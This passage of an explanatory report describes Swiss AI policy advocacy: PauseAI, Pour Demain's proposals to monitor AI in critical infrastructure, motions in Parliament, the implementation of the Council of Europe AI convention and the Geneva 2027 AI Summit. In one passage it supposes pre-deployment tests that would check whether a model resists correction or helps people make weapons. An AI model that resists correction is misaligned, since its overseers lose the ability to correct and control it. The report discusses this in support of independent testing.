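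In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, the French journalist Noyon (2026) lists the problems that sceptics think talk of an apocalypse hides: deskilled work, concentrated wealth, the carbon footprint of data centres and military use of AI. He then begins to doubt his own scepticism. He recalls that people who warned of a "hothouse" planet a decade ago were also accused of dramatising instead of looking closely at who would suffer and when. More gradual accounts of climate change took over, but the idea of catastrophe returned in research on tipping points.

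PauseAI has responded in practice by working with people who have other complaints about AI. It organised the February march in London with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harm today's AI products do to society. PauseAI's proposal would also ban training on copyrighted material, partly to slow the growth of inequality, and make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. On ownership, PauseAI partly agrees with Dubiau, arguing that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control. But under a pause on new models, the existing ones would keep the same owners and continue to affect jobs and energy use.

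There is little sign that concern about extinction has crowded out street protests about AI's present harms in Switzerland. *Centre de données* (de Richoufftz, 2026) describes protests against new data centres by Aufstände der Allmende, a collective from German-speaking Switzerland whose slogan says "the tech oligarchy" should get no drinking water. *«Journalismus braucht Menschenverstand»* (Schauwecker, 2026) reports that hundreds of journalists demonstrated in November against layoffs, replacement by AI and the lack of regulation of technology companies. Extinction may still get more than its share of newspaper coverage, which is closer to Dubiau's complaint.

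### What people in Switzerland think

The EPFL AI Center surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for a report on a citizens' assembly on AI. It found that 87 percent had used at least one AI tool and 70 percent had used ChatGPT, but only 47 percent called themselves familiar with AI. Opinions ranged from moderate optimism to worry. The centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025, and 40 citizens deliberated for four days and drew up proposals.

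These figures describe use and mood, not how many people would support a pause. PauseAI cites polls showing 64 to 69 percent support, but the respondents were American. It is also easy to support a pause in a poll when the question mentions no downsides.

More recently, Netzwoche's *Wie Bevölkerung, Unternehmen und Politik die KI-Zukunft gestalten können* (2026), an interview with Karsten Donnay, professor of digital democracy at the University of Zurich, reports that large parts of the Swiss population reject a future in which AI is everywhere. PauseAI Switzerland could look for supporters among them, though people who want fewer chatbots at work may have no opinion about the training of AI models in California.

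## What have Pour Demain and others asked of government and Parliament, and with what result?

Pour Demain's early proposals were modest compared with PauseAI's demand for a halt to training. The think tank asked the Swiss government to find out which AI systems hospitals, power companies and others use, and how well those systems work. In autumn 2026, members of Parliament went much further and called for international rules on the most serious risks of AI. The Federal Council opposes one of their motions. It supports another, according to a member who backs that motion.

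### A think tank that works with officials

Pour Demain develops its recommendations in talks with researchers, politicians, companies and civil society. David Marti, who leads its work on AI, has a background in physics and data science and used to work at the Federal Office for the Environment. According to his OECD profile, *David Marti*, he sits on an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards.

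That profile describes Pour Demain as a Swiss think tank, while *David Marti*, a portrait from the legal publisher Weblaw, describes it as a European one. Pour Demain does some work on EU policy, and its experts contributed to a policy brief on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which cover frontier AI. Its Swiss proposals of 2022 and 2023 deal with more ordinary systems.

### Monitoring without special powers

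During Parliament's summer session in 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out, Pour Demain held a workshop with Reatch, a think tank that tries to improve understanding between science and politics. Members of the National Council, civil servants, researchers and business representatives discussed whether the government should monitor AI. The two think tanks turned the results into a white paper, *Monitoring artificial intelligence*.

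They argued that the government mostly looked at its own use of AI, although most AI in Switzerland is used outside the federal administration. Nobody knew, for example, how often AI systems in the power supply make mistakes. Monitoring would show where AI is useful or dangerous. People would know when a machine is making decisions about them, and politicians would have better evidence. The white paper proposes two pilot projects.

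One proposed study would examine a single use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as image recognition in hospitals. The Federal Office of Public Health or the conference of cantonal health directors would commission the work, and a team from the administration or a university would carry it out. To find out how common the software is, the team would take a sample of hospitals and either survey them or search publications, patents and public announcements for signs of its use. Depending on the answer, the team could collect more detail or move on to another application.

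In the other project, which the white paper calls *meta-monitoring*, researchers would decide what to monitor next. They would draw up criteria, including AI's likely effect on society and the expected benefit of monitoring it, and use them to rank topics such as self-driving cars, surveillance, social media and weapons, paying special attention to neglected subjects. They would also test methods, from surveys of IT managers to automated web searches and possibly network scans. If the government did not want to start the project, an outside organisation could do so and use the results to try to persuade officials.

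Reatch and Pour Demain wanted the state to commission the monitoring so that it would answer questions politicians have. They also hoped officials would learn about AI in the process and avoid becoming dependent on outside experts. The universities would contribute technical knowledge but not set the goals.

The monitors would have almost no powers. They would study products already on the market, with no more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. The pilots could therefore start under existing legal mandates, and only broader monitoring might need new legislation. The monitors would not see a developer's internal safety tests or unreleased models, which would limit what they could learn about catastrophic risk. The scheme could help the government notice that many hospitals rely on the same unreliable program, but it would give little warning of a dangerous frontier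 model.

The white paper also raises the political objection that a programme that watches only AI might miss other important technologies. It argues that specialists on one technology produce better results than generalists, and that the government can watch other technologies as well. A more practical problem is that Switzerland had no clear definition of AI. The white paper suggests borrowing one from the OECD or the EU.

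### What 38 organisations told Pour Demain

For a 2023 study of critical infrastructure by Tobias Häberli, David Marti, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler, Pour Demain then interviewed experts from 38 Swiss energy and healthcare organisations about their use of AI.

According to a summary of Pour Demain's *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, both sectors will adopt AI rapidly. The expected benefits include more personalised treatment, less work for medical staff and a more resilient power grid. But the experts were unsure who would be liable for automated decisions, and worried about whether their organisations could use AI fairly, securely and under proper control. They also lacked evaluation schemes and certificates for AI like those for other technologies in their industries.

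The missing certificates support the case for monitoring, which Reatch and Pour Demain had described as a basis for conformity tests and quality labels. The interviews are weaker evidence on safety because they record what experts expect and fear, and experts may worry about control without having seen a system fail. Finding the error rates that the white paper called unknown would require measurements.

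### Similar questions in Parliament

Some members of Parliament were asking for much the same things. In *KI in der Gesellschaft und der Verwaltung*, Min Li Marti, a Social Democrat in the National Council, lists the main parliamentary requests on AI up to March 2023. She is not to be confused with David Marti of Pour Demain.

In March 2022, the Green National Councillor Meret Schneider submitted a motion for a programme to monitor AI and anticipate its progress. A year later the National Council had not dealt with it. In June 2022 she asked how the government could follow AI outside the federal administration, giving medical diagnosis and power cuts as examples. In March 2023, Niklaus Gugger asked about the legal basis for checking AI in healthcare, and Gerhard Andrey asked the same about energy. Healthcare and energy are the two sectors in Pour Demain's study. The overlap suggests that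 the think tank and these members were at least following the same debate, but Min Li Marti's slides do not mention Pour Demain, and Schneider's motion cannot have come out of the workshop because she submitted it beforehand.

In its answers in 2022, the Federal Council saw no need for a new general legal framework. Asked whether companies followed its principles for AI, it said it could not judge because its guidelines applied only to the federal administration. The white paper was meant to fill roughly this gap.

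One of these requests came close to addressing frontier AI. In December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the Green Liberal Jörg Mäder asked about the effects of general-purpose AI systems and whether the Federal Council should give them special attention in the Council of Europe's work on AI. It is unclear whether Pour Demain took part in the negotiations on the AI Convention.

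### A day at the Federal Office of Justice

Pour Demain took part when officials began to discuss how to put the Council of Europe's AI convention into Swiss law. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) held a participatory working day on 27 October 2025. The participant list, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*, has about 65 names, including David Marti of Pour Demain, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch and Thomas Mandelz of Digitale Gesellschaft, a digital-rights association. It does not include PauseAI, the student groups, the Simon Institute or ICT4Peace.

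Google, Microsoft, UBS, Swisscom and the business federation economiesuisse also sent people, as did cantons, universities, a trade union and a consumer association. Six members of Parliament, each from a different party, attended, including Andrey. Pour Demain therefore had direct access to the officials preparing the law, but so did many other organisations, several of them far larger.

Participants worked in small groups on one main topic in the morning and another in the afternoon. The preparatory booklet, the Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), lists nine topics: impact assessment, red lines, democracy, equality and non-discrimination, automated individual decisions, technical standards and codes of conduct, oversight, transparency, and innovation and research. None is frontier AI, though two could still matter for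 catastrophic risk.

Swiss law already requires a company or federal body to assess the impact of data processing that poses a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. Skipping the assessment brings no immediate penalty, but the data protection commissioner can order it and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs. The Bundesamt für Justiz considered this insufficient for the convention. An AI system can cause harm without processing personal data, and the existing assessment does not fully cover rights such as protection from discrimination. The convention may also require tests before a system's first use and after major changes. Someone worried about frontier AI could argue that these tests should check whether a model helps people make weapons or resists correction. Under the convention, officials would then have to connect those dangers to human rights, democracy or the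 rule of law, which should not be hard for a weapon that kills thousands of people.

On red lines, participants were asked whether Switzerland should ban certain uses of AI or impose a moratorium on them. The booklet's examples are emotion recognition and social scoring, where software rates people by their behaviour. A ban would be largely symbolic for public bodies, because the constitution already forbids them to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis, but private companies would need explicit new rules. The booklet's discussion of red lines does not cover the training of models.

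The agenda suited AlgorithmWatch and Digitale Gesellschaft better than a group concerned with extinction. Both argue from fundamental rights and typically cite people whom AI already affects, such as an applicant whom a program rejects because of her origin. The convention was written for such cases, which require no prediction about future technology, whereas a group warning of catastrophe has to persuade officials to prepare for something that has not happened. But AlgorithmWatch also wants action on the power of a few large companies, so it and a group concerned with extinction could both ask for independent tests of those companies' models.

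It is too early to tell what the officials took from the day, and until the consultation opens, no organisation can respond formally.

### Advice on the summit

Other organisations have focused their advice on the Geneva AI Summit. ICT4Peace, a Geneva-based foundation concerned with technology and peace, held a roundtable on 1 April 2026 during the GenAI Zürich conference. According to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*, the Swiss government had asked for the event, and about 40 people attended from government, business, universities and civil society. Thomas Schneider, vice-director of the Federal Office of Communications, and Markus Reubi, who leads the summit project at the foreign ministry, moderated the discussion.

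Only invited guests could attend, but anybody could send written comments through an open call. The organisers then submitted a report to the government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) found broad agreement among contributors that Switzerland should not try to compete on scale. They thought its strengths were the trust others place in it as a host and its skill at practical governance.

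Four months later, the Federal Council chose a motto for the summit that emphasizes trust, which fits this advice. The government may well have arrived at that emphasis alone, since Switzerland routinely presents itself as trustworthy. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) includes "safe use" in the summit's second priority. AI safety groups can cite this phrase, although it again concerns how people use AI and leaves out how companies train it.

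The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, works on international governance and has much more money than the student groups. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* mentions a two-year grant of 1,461,194 dollars to the institute for general support, almost seventy times what the same funder gave Lausanne AI Alignment for its training camp. The working day in 2025 was about Swiss law, so the institute's absence does not necessarily mean that officials overlooked it.

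### Two motions and two answers

In the autumn session of 2026, the Social Democrat Linda De Ventura and 14 other members of the National Council submitted a motion called "International rules for serious AI risks". It would require the Federal Council to use the Geneva AI Summit for an international process towards a treaty. The motion's opening, quoted by Inside IT, calls for the most ambitious possible agreement, binding under international law, to control serious risks from particularly capable AI. This is close to the AI safety groups' concerns, but such a treaty need not include the pause that PauseAI wants.

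Members of all parliamentary groups made their own call on 2 October. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) summarises the aim as minimum standards for the risks of the most capable models, with Switzerland taking the lead. The call's backers include members of the Greens and the right-wing Swiss People's Party, which rarely agree on technology policy.

The Federal Council opposed De Ventura's motion but reportedly supports a cross-party one. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, a column of 25 November, Andrey (2026) described a motion from all parliamentary groups for more ambition at the summit and the money to match, probably the formal version of the October call. He wrote that the Federal Council, after some hesitation, now recommends adopting the motion and speaks about the summit more ambitiously. Andrey is promoting the motion and has reason to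 present it as a success, but a recommendation to adopt it is a concrete step.

The most obvious difference between the motion the government accepted and the one it rejected is the binding treaty. Minimum standards can be voluntary, and they fit Rösti's preference for "minimal" rules, whereas De Ventura's text would commit Switzerland to seek an agreement that the United States or China might refuse. The number of supporters may also have mattered, since a government can more easily oppose 15 members than a proposal backed by every parliamentary group, including those of the governing parties.

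Andrey wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks from AI, comparable to those for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemical or biological substances. His model for Geneva is Basel, where countries have negotiated banking rules for more than fifty years. The Basel standards have no legal force until countries write them into national law. AI standards could work the same way without a treaty, as long as the countries with the leading developers adopted them.

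Andrey also proposes an independent testing body. AI developers largely test their own models today, and he argues that rules will not last unless somebody else can check the results. He would give this job to the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, modelled on the federal laboratory in Spiez that analyses chemical and biological hazards. This goes well beyond the 2022 proposal by Reatch and Pour Demain, which would have given monitors only the access a customer has. But a Swiss institute could test an unreleased American model only if the developer or the American government allowed it, and Andrey does not explain in his column how Switzerland would get that access.

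He also suggests a decentralised "AI CERN" for research, to which Switzerland would contribute the Apertus language model and the Alps supercomputer. This helps explain why the proposal appeals across party lines, since a member who cares little about extinction can support it for the research funding and prestige.

Parliament can still adopt either motion against the Federal Council's recommendation. Andrey does not credit Pour Demain or any other civil-society group as a source of these ideas. He and David Marti both attended the working day in 2025, so they had an opportunity to talk, but this does not show that one persuaded the other.

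### The other group in Parliament

Three days after the cross-party call, the new parliamentary group on AI announced its formation. Its founders timed this to come before the consultation and the summit. Its president, Dominik Blunschy, argues that members must understand how AI works before they decide on rules for it.

Understanding here means seeing AI in use, and Bühlmann reports plans for visits to companies and institutions. Salesforce, which sells AI software, and swissAI, whose members use it, have no vote, but they can influence which applications the visitors see by supplying topics and examples. A company can easily demonstrate a program that answers customers' questions, but the risks in De Ventura's motion are harder to show because they involve models still in development or behaviour that appears only in specialised tests.

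A member of Parliament can support both the group and the cross-party motion, since Blunschy wants clear limits on AI where they are necessary. But the group has a secretariat and a regular programme, so its supporters will still have contact with members after the summit.
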